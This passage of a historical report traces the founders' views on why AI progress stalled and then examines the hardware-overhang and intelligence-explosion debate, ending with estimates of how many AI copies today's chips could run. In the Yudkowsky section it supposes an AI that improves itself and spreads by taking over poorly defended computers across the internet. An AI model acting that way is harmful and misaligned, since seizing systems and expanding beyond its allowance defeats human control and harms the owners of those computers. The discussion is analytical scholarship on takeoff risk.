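
### What each method lacks

Minsky did not think the existing methods were useless, but he listed a weakness for each in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (2008), a symposium handout. This report adds the descriptions in the middle column.

| Method | How it works | What Minsky thought was wrong |
|---|---|---|
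| Reinforcement learning | Learns from rewards | Needs better credit assignment |
| Rule-based systems | Apply if-then rules | Do not scale up well |
| Neural networks | Learn the strengths of connections | Do not support reflective thought |
| Statistical methods | Find regularities in data | Do not support good abstractions |
| Formal logic | Deduces new sentences from old ones | Too rigid to make use of analogies |
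| Genetic programs | Vary programs and keep the successful ones | Cannot represent knowledge of what not to do |
| Baby machines | Start with little knowledge and learn like an infant | Never reached high levels of thought |
| Insect-like robots | React directly to their surroundings | Never reached high levels of thought |

The last two entries record only what had happened up to 2008, so they do not show whether baby machines failed because they lacked the right initial structure or because they had too little computing power and experience. Minsky thought the structure was at fault, and remarked that nobody can teach algebra to a cat. He allowed that the idea of a baby machine might be sound but said that nobody yet knew how to make one work. His complaint about neural networks is stronger because it concerns the limits of what they can do. He thought that a network's numerical connections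 were opaque to any process that tried to reason about them, and that they made it hard to represent relations among three things, such as a person giving a book to somebody.

He also tried to work out which method suits which problem. Minsky, Singh and Sloman, in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, described a meeting held in the Virgin Islands in April 2002, at which Minsky presented a "causal diversity matrix". It sorts problems by the number of causes at work and the size of the effect that each one has:

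- Problems with few causes and small effects are easy.
- Many causes with small effects suit statistics and neural networks. For example, a program can decide whether part of a picture shows skin or cloud by adding up evidence from many points, none of which matters much.
- Few causes with large effects suit logic. An example is checking a computer program, where a single wrong bit can change everything.
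- Problems with a moderate number of causes, each with a modest effect, suit analogies with past cases. Much ordinary social reasoning may be of this kind.
- Problems with many causes and large effects are intractable, and Minsky's advice was to find a better representation.

An organising part could use the matrix to choose a method, but the matrix is a set of claims about what each method can do, and there was already evidence against its divisions. Minsky and his co-authors called it a first draft and acknowledged that statistical methods had moved into areas once handled by rules, such as parsing sentences. If one method can keep expanding beyond the area the matrix gives it, there is less need for a part that chooses among methods.

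McCarthy accepted part of this argument despite his long commitment to logic. He was first author, with Minsky and others, of a 2002 paper on diverse architectures for common sense. Storry (2007), a student summarising the paper, wrote that it starts from the view that common-sense reasoning is too hard for any single AI technique.

### Why can't you push with a string?

Minsky gave his plainest summary in *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a November 2010 interview for the American television science series NOVA. He said that "you mustn't look for a magic bullet" and should look instead for 20 or 30 ways to solve different kinds of problems, together with "some kind of higher administrative device" to work out which one a problem needs. He didn't think building an intelligent machine was very hard, but he didn't believe one would emerge from any particular program without a good architecture.

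Minsky illustrated what was missing with the fact that you can pull something with a string but can't push it. No machine he had heard of could answer a question that depended on knowing this. When the interviewer asked about Watson, the IBM computer built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Minsky said he couldn't tell whether it would ever understand why a string can't push things. He explained that the string bends and does not transmit the force, though he admitted that an average person might find this hard to put into words.

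Minsky said in the same interview that answering a question takes no intelligence "if you have the answer in a list", and he had put the fact about string in such a list himself. *Part VI. Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, lists it with the facts that loose strings tangle, that a string breaks when pulled too hard, and that one should fill a package before tying it up. A program with access to that chapter could copy the answer, so a better test would change the case, for example by asking about a string that has frozen stiff.

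### One mechanism for everything

Allen Newell wanted a single set of mechanisms to account for all of thinking. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom he built Soar, a program that treated every task as a search through possible states and kept all its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules did not determine what to do next, Soar ran a smaller search to decide and stored the result as a new rule, so that it would not get stuck there again. At the meeting in the Virgin Islands, the AI researcher Ken Forbus described Soar as an attempt to unify and eliminate components, whereas Minsky wanted to accumulate them.

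When Soar gets stuck, it always starts another search, whereas Minsky's machine uses "critics" to diagnose the difficulty and then switches to a different kind of thinking. Newell's best argument for one mechanism was that anyone can invent a separate theory for each result in psychology, but making one set of mechanisms fit all the results is much harder.

Minsky replied to this way of thinking in general by accusing psychologists of "physics envy", the wish to find a few laws like Newton's. He pointed out that a brain has hundreds of distinct parts, and argued that evolution added many of them to correct defects in older ones. This is reasonable evidence about how brains evolved, but it doesn't show that a machine needs so many parts. McCarthy had warned Moravec about a similar inference. Minsky's 2008 handout also quoted the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the small columns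 of cells in different areas of the cortex were considerably similar, though their connections and operations were not identical. Both Minsky and a defender of a uniform mechanism could cite this finding.

Soar's developers later added separate memories for facts and past episodes, as well as learning from rewards, which gives Minsky's view some support. But they made these additions to a program that already worked. In *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds*, Jackson names Soar as one of the three systems on which researchers based a proposed "Standard Model" of the mind.

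Connectionists, the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s, offered another uniform mechanism. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a network with several layers could learn by passing its errors backwards to work out how much each inner connection had contributed to them. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert asked whether the small demonstrations of this method would hold up on large problems. They thought that the brain's powers came from many specialised networks connected in particular ways, and that one uniform network would not be enough.

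A demonstration from 1986 shows that the question about size was fair. A network learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical, and its connection strengths settled in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so that mismatches between different pairs of digits could not cancel out. For the same solution to work on a hundred digits, the strongest connection would have to be more than 500 trillion times as strong as the weakest. A different arrangement of units could compare the pairs separately without such large numbers, but the example doesn't show whether a network could learn that arrangement. Minsky had his own reason for doubting that size would help, since he recalled that larger networks had sometimes made SNARC perform worse.

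### Why so little of it ran

In a 2003 talk, partly transcribed in The Understanding Group's *Marvin Minsky at TEDMED3*, Minsky said that nobody had ever built a machine that could recognise obstacles and had different ways to think, and that he was starting a project to build one. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) described the plan. The machine would have agents "numbering perhaps in the millions", only some of them active at a time. It would keep several representations of the same situation synchronised, so that a new way to think would not have to start from nothing.

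For example, a robot might plan a path that takes it close to Robbie, another robot that talks a lot. The planner records only positions, but the system also passes the fact that Robbie is nearby to a separate set of rules about social life. These rules predict a delay, which could trigger a critic that sends the planner to look for a better path. For this to work, programmers would have to link the representations for every kind of fact that more than one method needs. Many of the critics existed only as "pre-formal English statements", which a computer could not run.

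At the 2002 meeting, Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum pointed out that people agreed about the architecture but nobody had said exactly what its components would be. Some participants thought that even a simple world of blocks would need hundreds of thousands or millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge. The project needed many people working to a common plan, but Minsky complained that most researchers preferred to perfect a single method. Several of his students built parts of the theory. Singh, who had taken it furthest, completed his thesis in 2005 and died the following year.

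The plan also needed a much faster computer than Minsky usually said was necessary. If a million agents shared the 1 MHz computer that he told Sabbatini would be enough, each could carry out at most one instruction a second. If only one in a hundred was active, each active agent would get at most a hundred instructions a second, and fewer if the computer also had to keep the inactive ones up to date. Minsky's remark in *Smart Machines* that the computers of 1996 were powerful enough to simulate such minds fits his theory better. He added that people must describe the minds clearly enough for programmers to program them, and nobody had done so.

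This also made the theory difficult to refute. When participants at the 2002 meeting asked whether one reflective level might be enough, Minsky replied that theories which still explained so little should have more parts. He had said much the same about frames in 1974, calling it too early to insist on simplicity. That is sensible advice for someone collecting ideas, but it means that no failure counts against the theory, because its defenders can always add another critic or level.

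Two results would have counted against Minsky's idea. One was a large system with 20 or 30 good methods and a working organiser that still broke down as easily as a program with a single method. Nobody built enough of the system to find out. The other was a uniform system that learned common sense across many kinds of problem without anyone designing its parts, which Minsky did not expect. Even then, he could have replied that the system had formed a society of different methods inside itself. The 2004 plan had already moved a little toward learning by suggesting that each way to think might train "a learning device" to judge which critics and selectors had been most useful. If a machine can learn how to choose among its methods, it might learn the methods too, leaving researchers much less to design by hand.

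## The founders explain why the field stalled, 1983 to 2011

The founders gave several explanations for the slow progress of AI. Minsky complained that researchers preferred to perfect a single method. Other explanations were the neglect of learning, impatient sponsors, the lure of business and a shortage of university posts. One can ask whether each supposed cause came before the stall, and whether the remedy it suggested resembles what later worked.

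### The neglect of learning

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned from its own games, revisited his forecasts from twenty years earlier in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), a draft address to AI researchers. In 1962 he had suspected that existing machines could already outperform people in most kinds of mental activity, "were we but smart enough to write the right kinds of programs". He therefore held much the same view of hardware as McCarthy and Minsky.

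In 1964 he had published a forecast for 1984 that assumed computers would be 100 to 1,000 times as fast as those of the day, much cheaper, and able to learn from experience and talk with their users. By 1983 he thought the faster and cheaper machines had arrived, and that most of his forecasts about accounting, automation and personal computers had come true. But computers still could not learn or converse, and he wrote that his AI predictions were nearly as far from coming true as they had been in 1963.

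This is weaker evidence than it looks that speed was not the obstacle, because Samuel's examples of the faster machines were the IBM PC and the Cray. The PC was no faster than the computers AI laboratories had used in the 1960s, and few AI researchers had access to a Cray. Even a thousandfold increase would have fallen far short of what Moravec had asked for.

Samuel believed "the chief reason" AI had disappointed him was that researchers had not studied learning vigorously enough. He quoted the first volume of *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, which said that learning was not noticeable in AI systems. The third volume gave 388 pages to learning and inductive inference, but he thought an embarrassing amount of that space covered work about twenty years old, mainly his own. He also thought researchers were approaching conversation the wrong way. Children learn to talk whether or not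 their parents try to teach them, so he wanted researchers to have the machine learn language.

Samuel did not list a shortage of machine time among his reasons for this neglect, though his own work had depended on plenty of it. IBM disliked its engineers spending company time on checkers, but his program could run continuously for as long as anyone wanted, which made it useful for testing new computers. When several IBM 704s were on the test floor, the crews let him use them from eleven at night until seven in the morning, and once he ran learning experiments on four of them for most of the night. Few graduate students could have had four mainframes to themselves. If learning experiments need long runs, this may be partly why students avoided them.

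### Impatient sponsors and full universities

Samuel's reasons concerned people and money. Graduate students did much of the research and chose topics that would quickly earn them a degree. Sponsors also wanted quick results. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had set a five-year schedule for speech recognition when he thought the job needed ten, and an earlier crash programme in machine translation had got "exactly nowhere". Companies lured able researchers into knowledge engineering, which meant building programs from experts' rules, and many university researchers drifted into applications on their own. He also said that fads led researchers to neglect work that later became a bottleneck.

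Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for most of its existence, gave a similar account at a symposium on 3 May 2011. According to the transcript, MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines* (2011), he offered to simulate Minsky's opinion of the last twenty years of progress, and then apparently said nothing for a moment. Winston thought things had gone wrong in the 1980s. AI turned out to be useful, and commercial work distracted the field, which he said never recovered. The Cold War also ended, and sponsors who had been content to support science began to ask for short-term goals and demonstrations.

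Samuel was already complaining about this impatience in 1983, so the end of the Cold War cannot be its original cause. The evidence for commercial distraction is stronger, since Samuel described it while it was happening. Commerce does not always slow research down, but if Samuel and Winston were right, it did in the 1980s because writing rules for one customer's problem taught researchers little about the next.

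Minsky blamed the stall on the loss of good places to do research. As NOVA reported in 2010, he thought the great laboratories had disappeared because companies could no longer start projects that would take ten years to pay off. Until the 1970s almost all his students became professors, but afterwards almost none did, because the universities were full. He estimated that people in developed countries were living about fifteen years longer than in 1950, and said that few professors retired as a result. At the 2011 symposium he added that new professors had about six years to win tenure, which discouraged long projects. In the early 1950s, someone at Bell Laboratories had told him and McCarthy not to work on any problem that would take less than 30 years. He gave the figure as 40 years when he told the story to Discover magazine after *The Emotion Machine* came out.

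The dates don't fit these explanations very well. *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (Kurzweil Library, 2003) summarises a speech at Boston University in which Minsky said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Yet in 2010 he thought that progress had continued into the 1980s, and that universities stopped expanding in about 1980. If the field stalled in the 1970s, a shortage of jobs that began at the end of that decade cannot have caused it. Longer lives also don't explain the early part of the shortage well, since American universities could force professors to retire at 70 until 1994. At least one great laboratory was also still open in 1989, when Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits.

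Minsky was probably right that short grants discouraged the sort of work he wanted. He told Discover that government agencies now expected researchers to say exactly what they would do in each month of a contract, whereas the National Science Foundation had once been able to fund people instead of proposals. He thought that with five good programmers he could build the machine described in *The Emotion Machine* in three to five years. A sponsor could reasonably have doubted this estimate of 15 to 25 person-years, since Lenat's Cyc project used about 2,000 to build only a store of knowledge.

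### A field divided by method

The founders also blamed the way researchers had divided up the field. Minsky told the science writer John Horgan in May 1993 that people in AI were "defining smaller and smaller subspecialties" and were not open to doing things differently. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised version of his original profile, Horgan (2026) reports that Minsky traced this to "the investment principle", which holds that people keep doing what they have learned to do well instead of looking for new solutions. Minsky applied the principle to science in general, so it does not explain why AI suffered more from it than fields that were advancing quickly.

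Later he attacked particular methods. Techdirt's *Where's HAL?* (2001) recommended his talk at that year's Game Developers Conference, especially for its criticisms of genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection. In 2003 he called small robots the worst fad, because graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart. He complained to Discover that the field had run out of "high-level thinkers". He estimated that 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks and 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction, but only three or four on reasoning by analogy. He thought people used analogy to find, among perhaps 50 million small anecdotes, the few that bear on a new problem.

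His estimates suggest that AI had plenty of researchers, but that they were mostly working on things he did not consider important. In the 2008 handout that listed the weaknesses of existing methods, Minsky wrote that physicists win Nobel Prizes for recognising what is wrong with a theory, whereas AI researchers conceal limitations to keep their investors. His example was the limitations of neural networks that have no feedback connections. He also wrote there that no program could tell a dog from a cat, recognise objects in typical rooms or answer questions that four-year-olds can.

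At the 2011 symposium, Winston said that researchers in the 1980s began to group themselves around mechanisms instead of problems, which he called "mechanistic Balkanization". They founded separate conferences for neural networks, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference, and attendees tended to choose problems that their mechanism could handle. University job advertisements used the same labels. While on a hiring committee in about 1995, Winston had a nightmare in which Jesus applied for a professorship at MIT and received the standard rejection letter, with a note that the department was not looking for a theologian that year.

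Winston's description is plausible, but it is less clear than he thought how the situation he described affected progress. A conference devoted to one method can keep people working on it when the rest of the field has lost interest. Neural network researchers had their own meetings and students throughout the years when most of the founders expected little from neural networks. If everyone had organised their work around the problems the founders considered fundamental, fewer people would have spent twenty years improving networks.

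Winston's remedy was to study how people understand stories. He drew on the anthropologist Ian Tattersall's idea that modern humans and Neanderthals made similar stone tools for a long time, until something changed in our species about 60,000 years ago. Winston suspected that the change was an ability to combine concepts without limit, which let people describe events and string them into stories. He also thought that understanding stories required perception. People who are told that Sebastian kissed Erin know at once that he touched her, and Winston believed that they know this by imagining the scene rather than by deduction. He wanted researchers to describe such an ability, state it as a computational problem, propose a solution, build the system, and then look for the principles that made it work. Without the last step, he said, they would be like the Romans, who could improve their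 catapults but lacked Newton's mechanics to understand them.

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress, and the demand to exploit existing results, had led many people to narrow the definition of AI so that human beings kept part of the task. A program might work well once a person had decided which facts were relevant, but he counted that decision as part of human-level AI. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, made a similar argument in a 2005 essay, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines could do. He wanted researchers to build one system that started with a few basic abilities and could be taught any of these jobs, instead of a special system for each. This was close to Turing's child machine, and it made learning central,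 as Samuel had done.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who led the development of expert systems, thought that a program's power came mainly from its knowledge of its subject and much less from how it reasoned. Samuel credited Feigenbaum and his students with ending the long influence of the Dartmouth meeting, but he also thought that the knowledge engineering Feigenbaum promoted was drawing people away from research. Lenat had extended Feigenbaum's idea to common sense with Cyc, and in *Computers versus Common Sense*, the summary of a talk, he still blamed AI's slow progress on missing everyday knowledge.

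### Four things that might be wrong

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, did not commit himself to one cause at first. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an article in the journal *Nature*, asked why neither AI nor artificial life, the attempt to build systems that behave like living things, had produced anything that people could mistake for a living creature for more than an instant. He listed four possibilities:

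- **Wrong parameters.** Researchers might have the right models with a few numbers badly chosen. Neural networks might work much better with five layers of artificial neurons instead of the usual three, or artificial evolution with populations of 100,000 instead of about a thousand.
- **Too little complexity.** They might have all the necessary ideas and components but not have put enough of them together in one model.
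- **Too little computing power.** The methods might be adequate and the machines too slow.
- **Something unimagined.** The models might lack a feature of living systems that nobody had thought of.

Brooks thought the first explanation was unlikely because somebody would have stumbled on a much better set of numbers by then, and rapid progress would have followed. He also doubted that so many different models of living things could all fall just below some threshold of complexity.

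Brooks took computing power more seriously and used chess as his example. He wrote that Richard Greenblatt's MacHack program of 1965 already contained the essential ideas of Deep Blue, but it examined only a few thousand moves a second, tens of thousands of times fewer. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov said that the machine seemed to play as if it had a plan, though it had no planning stage and only searched deeper than earlier programs. More speed had produced behaviour that looked different in kind, and Brooks thought the same might happen with models of intelligence.

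Brooks gave most of his attention to the fourth possibility, that something was missing. It might be a new physical ingredient, as the physicist Roger Penrose had proposed for consciousness, or a new piece of mathematics. Brooks compared it to computation. If scientists who had never invented computers found one, they could measure its electrical signals for years, but he suspected that they would have to reinvent the idea of computation before they could explain what it was doing. A good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned that idea in a few days. The missing principle might be just as simple, and finding it might let researchers build machines that could pick out objects from their background and recognise them.

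Brooks evidently found this possibility attractive. In *Beyond Computation* (2002), he said that he had stopped building humanoid robots in 2001 so that he could study the difference between living and non-living matter. The announcement for his May 2002 seminar, *Living Machines*, opens with the question "What if we are missing something?"

The *Nature* list is the clearest account of the options from these years, but his reason for dismissing the first possibility depends on the third. Researchers could have stumbled on the right number of layers only if they could test larger networks quickly. If each trial takes months on the available machines, they run few trials and can miss a good combination for a long time. The list also omits data. A five-layer network might do no better than a three-layer one if it has too few examples to learn from.

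### Hardware and data

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who worked on neural networks in Switzerland and Munich, came closest to the opposite diagnosis. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2006), he attributed "much of the progress in practical AI" in the 1990s and 2000s to better hardware, which was becoming about a thousand times faster per euro every decade. He also credited the World Wide Web, which made so much data available. He saw few, if any, fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs. Speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision, he wrote, used rather simple probabilistic methods that needed a lot of computation and became feasible on personal computers mainly because the computers had become much faster. Like Brooks, he pointed out that the program that beat Kasparov was fairly standard.

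Schmidhuber thought that the early prophets of human-level AI had discredited the field by expecting success with "just a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power". By his account, the supercomputers of 2006 had about one per cent of a brain's power, and those of 2031 would have 10,000 times the power of a brain. He expected many hard tasks to become easy then, without fundamental changes to the algorithms.

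Schmidhuber did not think hardware was enough for everything. He called AI's turn from rules of thumb to formal theory the most important recent event in the field. His main example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that uses its past experience as well as possible to gain reward. AIXI predicts what will happen next by considering every computable explanation of what it has seen, so no real computer can run it. Schmidhuber expected such theory to merge with practical methods such as recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections let them remember earlier inputs. He agreed with the founders that ideas mattered, but he thought researchers already had some of the most important ones.

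At the 2011 symposium, Steven Pinker, the psychologist who chaired the panel, asked the linguist Noam Chomsky and Minsky whether the field's future lay in learning from massive amounts of statistical information. Chomsky granted that statistics could help if researchers combined them with knowledge of how language works. In the 1950s he had assumed that one could find word boundaries by looking for places where the next sound is hard to predict. His former student Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables, but that it works much better if a program also knows that each word has one main stress.

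Chomsky thought that statistics without such knowledge succeeded only in an odd sense. He said someone could film the view from his office window until they could predict what would happen next better than any physicist, and learn no physics from it. The session ended before Minsky could answer. Chomsky's argument is a serious objection to treating prediction as explanation, but it does not show that a machine trained on enough data would not work.

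Some people at the symposium did consider computing power. According to MIT News' *Of minds and machines*, one of the organisers, Tomaso Poggio, thought the time was right for another wave of interest in AI, partly because of the massive computing power then available. Another organiser, Joshua Tenenbaum, said that with enough resources one could build a system to match people, or even experts, at any well-defined task, but that no machine could do everything a person can.

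### What each diagnosis would have paid for

Most of the diagnoses imply advice for anyone funding AI. The table compares that advice and shows whether each writer blamed a shortage of compute or data, or credited either with progress.

| Who | What held AI back | Where to look for progress | Compute or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel | Neglect of learning | Machines that learn, including learning to talk | Neither |
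| Minsky, in Discover | Reliance on single methods, impatient funders | A machine with many ways to think | Neither, unless stored anecdotes count as data |
| Winston, at MIT | Commerce, short-term funding, division by method | Understanding stories | Neither |
| Lenat | Missing common-sense facts | Collecting those facts | A kind of data, mostly written by hand |
| Brooks | Perhaps something unimagined | New concepts or mathematics | Compute, as one possibility |
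| Schmidhuber | Slow machines, at least in practical AI | Faster hardware, learning networks and formal theory | Both |

The first large change came in autumn 2012, less than a year and a half after the symposium, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won a photo-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their neural network had eight layers of adjustable connections. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games.

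Schmidhuber's account fits this result best, because the network was an old kind of program with far more computation and data. Formal theory of the sort he admired played little part. Brooks had considered more layers and thought them unlikely to be the answer. Winston's stories, Minsky's many ways to think and Lenat's facts contributed nothing. But this is one result in vision, and it is weak evidence on whether their proposals would help with the rest of human-level AI.

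Samuel was right about learning, but nearly thirty years early. If sponsors had taken his advice in 1983, researchers would have had computers of about 1 MIPS and no collection of a million labelled photographs. They might have improved learning methods but could not have trained a network like the Toronto one, and a sponsor who wanted results in five years would probably have concluded that learning did not work.

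Minsky's complaint about funding also holds up better than his advice on what to fund. In 2004, when neural networks were unfashionable, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support a group under Hinton. This was much like the patient support for people that Minsky had asked for, though it went to a method he expected little from. After 2012, large companies with money to spare hired many of the field's leading researchers and gave them laboratories, which put most of their effort into making neural networks larger.

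## If only an insight is missing, could AI arrive suddenly? 1965 to 2026

Whether they blamed funders, fashion or the neglect of learning for the stall, most of the founders thought that the computers were already good enough. If they were right, the missing idea could take effect very quickly once somebody had it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An old computer is fast enough to run a human-level program, and only an idea is missing.
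2. Nobody can say when the idea will come, and it may take decades.
3. Meanwhile engineers keep making computers faster and cheaper, and people keep buying them for other purposes.
4. When somebody has the idea and writes the program, the world therefore has far more computing power than one copy needs.
5. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so its owner can run as many copies as the available machines will hold, or fewer copies at a higher speed.
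6. The copies can do what people do, including research on AI, so they may go on to improve the program.

McCarthy accepted the first two steps and came close to accepting the last. He answered "I think yes" to the question of whether an AI system might raise itself to higher levels of intelligence by thinking about AI, but added that the field was not yet at a level where this could begin. He did not discuss what a large stock of faster computers would mean for such a system. Salamon (2011) did, in an essay for the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. She believed that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, there might be enough hardware to run AIs at far more than human speed by the time somebody designed the software.

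The founders' arguments don't quite establish step 4, because they covered only running a finished program. Step 4 also requires that people can get from the idea to the program without much computing. If the program has to train for a long time, or if finding the idea takes thousands of trial runs, researchers may have to wait for large machines and will probably see partial successes on the way.

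### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

Step 6 is the oldest part of the argument. I. J. Good, one of the field's early optimists, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than itself. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument does not depend on spare computers. Like McCarthy, though, Good thought that understanding was missing. He wrote that people would have to know more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells hold meanings and memories.

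In late 2008 Robin Hanson, by then an economics professor at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute debated in a long series of blog posts whether AI could arrive suddenly, a scenario they called "foom". *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) restated the founders' claim as a warning. Because "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory", Yudkowsky wrote, people had very fast computers that they did not know how to use for thinking, and getting AI right could produce a sudden jolt. He called this surplus of computing power, beyond what a new AI program would need, a hardware overhang.

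As part of his evidence, Yudkowsky compared components, as Turing had. A 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second, while a nerve cell fires about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky expected the objection that billions of nerve cells work at once. He suspected that the brain makes up for its slowness by using this parallelism mostly to look up stored results. He also suspected that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person while using less total computing power than the brain. One of his readers replied that the brain's parallelism was not like that at all, but neither had a measurement that would settle the question.

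Yudkowsky also imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It might then take over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing made it only ten times as quick at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five. He wrote that the human line took about five million years to grow a brain five times as large, whereas a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

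He did not think hardware was enough. He wrote that he would not fear Lenat's Cyc "even if ran on a computer the size of the Moon". McCarthy had told Moravec much the same in 1976.

Hanson doubted that anything so valuable would depend on a few insights. His example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects their posts, was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated on-screen text editing, video conferencing and hypertext. If any small group with the right ideas could have improved its own tools until it outpaced everyone else, it was this one. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would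 have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

The example is good, though Engelbart's tools still needed people to use them, and an AI that does research would not. Hanson argued more generally that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely when information leaks to the others. He still held this view years later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described intelligence as a collection of many tools, none fully general.

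The founders disagreed about how many insights were missing. McCarthy's joke about 1.7 Einsteins suggests one or two large discoveries, which could make a program work where nothing had worked before. Minsky wanted a machine with 20 or 30 ways to think and an organiser. A machine with ten of them should be useful, and one with fifteen more useful, so human-level AI would arrive gradually even if computers have been fast enough all along. Lenat's view fits a sudden arrival even less well, because it relies on people entering facts one at a time. Hanson defended Lenat, arguing that if architecture matters less than people think, a sudden leap through better architecture is also less plausible.

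*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later compared the two men's predictions with events. Hanson did better on compute, because someone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been much more surprised by how much computing the AI of the following decade used. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied that more computing improves any method that works at all.

### Why a late arrival might be sharper

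In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, also of the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, who had disputed Moravec's brain estimate in 1998, asked what this would mean for the timing of human-level AI. They began from the hardware forecasts of Moravec and others, who argued that cheap human-level computing would lead to human-level AI within about two decades, and so before 2060. Sandberg described the rest of their argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

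If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more machines. If software is the limit, hardware will already be more than powerful enough when the missing idea arrives, so the makers can run many copies at once. For example, if the computing that a given sum buys doubles every two years, and the idea comes twenty years after one copy became affordable, the same sum will run 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, copies on the first day.

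Sandberg thought the evidence leaned towards software being the limiting factor. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and about twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He put this down to serial bottlenecks. Important inventions are rare, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten years, and researchers have to wait for an experiment's results before moving on.

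He concluded that an early arrival should be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that is "late but smooth". But Minsky's and Hanson's views are coherent arguments for a late, smooth arrival. If many separate pieces of software are missing, progress can be slow for decades, and each new piece can use the faster hardware as soon as somebody finds it.

The serial bottlenecks are also a problem for his account of what happens next. If ten thousand people cannot hurry the next invention, ten thousand copies of an AI may not be able to either. Faster thinking would help, but it would not shorten an experiment that takes a month. Anyone who uses these bottlenecks to explain the long wait for the first idea should expect some of the same delay before the second.

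Sandberg worried most about an insight that came after years of disappointment, because societies would be unprepared and competitors would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. He mentioned deliberately slowing hardware progress as one response, but asked who would want that. He also mentioned speeding up research on copying human brains into computers, in the hope of reaching human-level machines while hardware was still scarce.

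Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, took up the hardware overhang in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treated the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, as design effort divided by what he called recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. An overhang increases design effort, because copies of the AI can work as designers, and it lowers recalcitrance for as long as simply adding machines makes the system better.

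The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the conclusion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Bostrom thought that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, when in fact the effort had kept growing. If each doubling takes more work than the last, a larger workforce of AIs may not make progress any faster. Thorstad also argues, correctly, that the suggestion that we could be a single software insight away from an explosion restates the hypothesis and gives no evidence for it. The argument assumes that such an insight exists, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the brain.

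### How many copies?

The number of copies that could run is the total speed of the available machines divided by the speed one copy needs. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the low precision that neural networks use. Suppose the world's AI chips together equal 20 million H100s, or 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. The 20 million is a round assumption, but an error of two or three times matters little next to the uncertainty about how much computation a mind requires. Suppose also that a human-level program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which lies between Moravec's and Sandberg's figures for the brain.

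| Speed one copy needs (FLOP per second) | Copies on all the world's AI chips | Copies for a company with 1 per cent of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 20 billion | 200 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | 200 |

In the middle row, the copies could do the work of about 84 million people with forty-hour weeks, since a program can work all 168 hours. In the top row, there are more than two copies for each person alive. In the bottom row, a company would have the equivalent of a medium-sized firm, which would be remarkable but unlikely to transform the world in a week. The same insight could therefore have very different consequences, depending on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

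McCarthy's own figure allows far more copies than any in the table. If a 1 MIPS computer is enough, and one instruction counts as one FLOP, the chips are fast enough to run 2 × 10¹⁶ copies, or about 2.5 million for each living person. Memory would limit the number to far fewer. An H100 is fast enough to run a billion copies, but if each needs its own CD-ROM of knowledge, as Minsky estimated, only about 120 will fit in its 80 gigabytes. Copies that share one store of knowledge would take up less memory.

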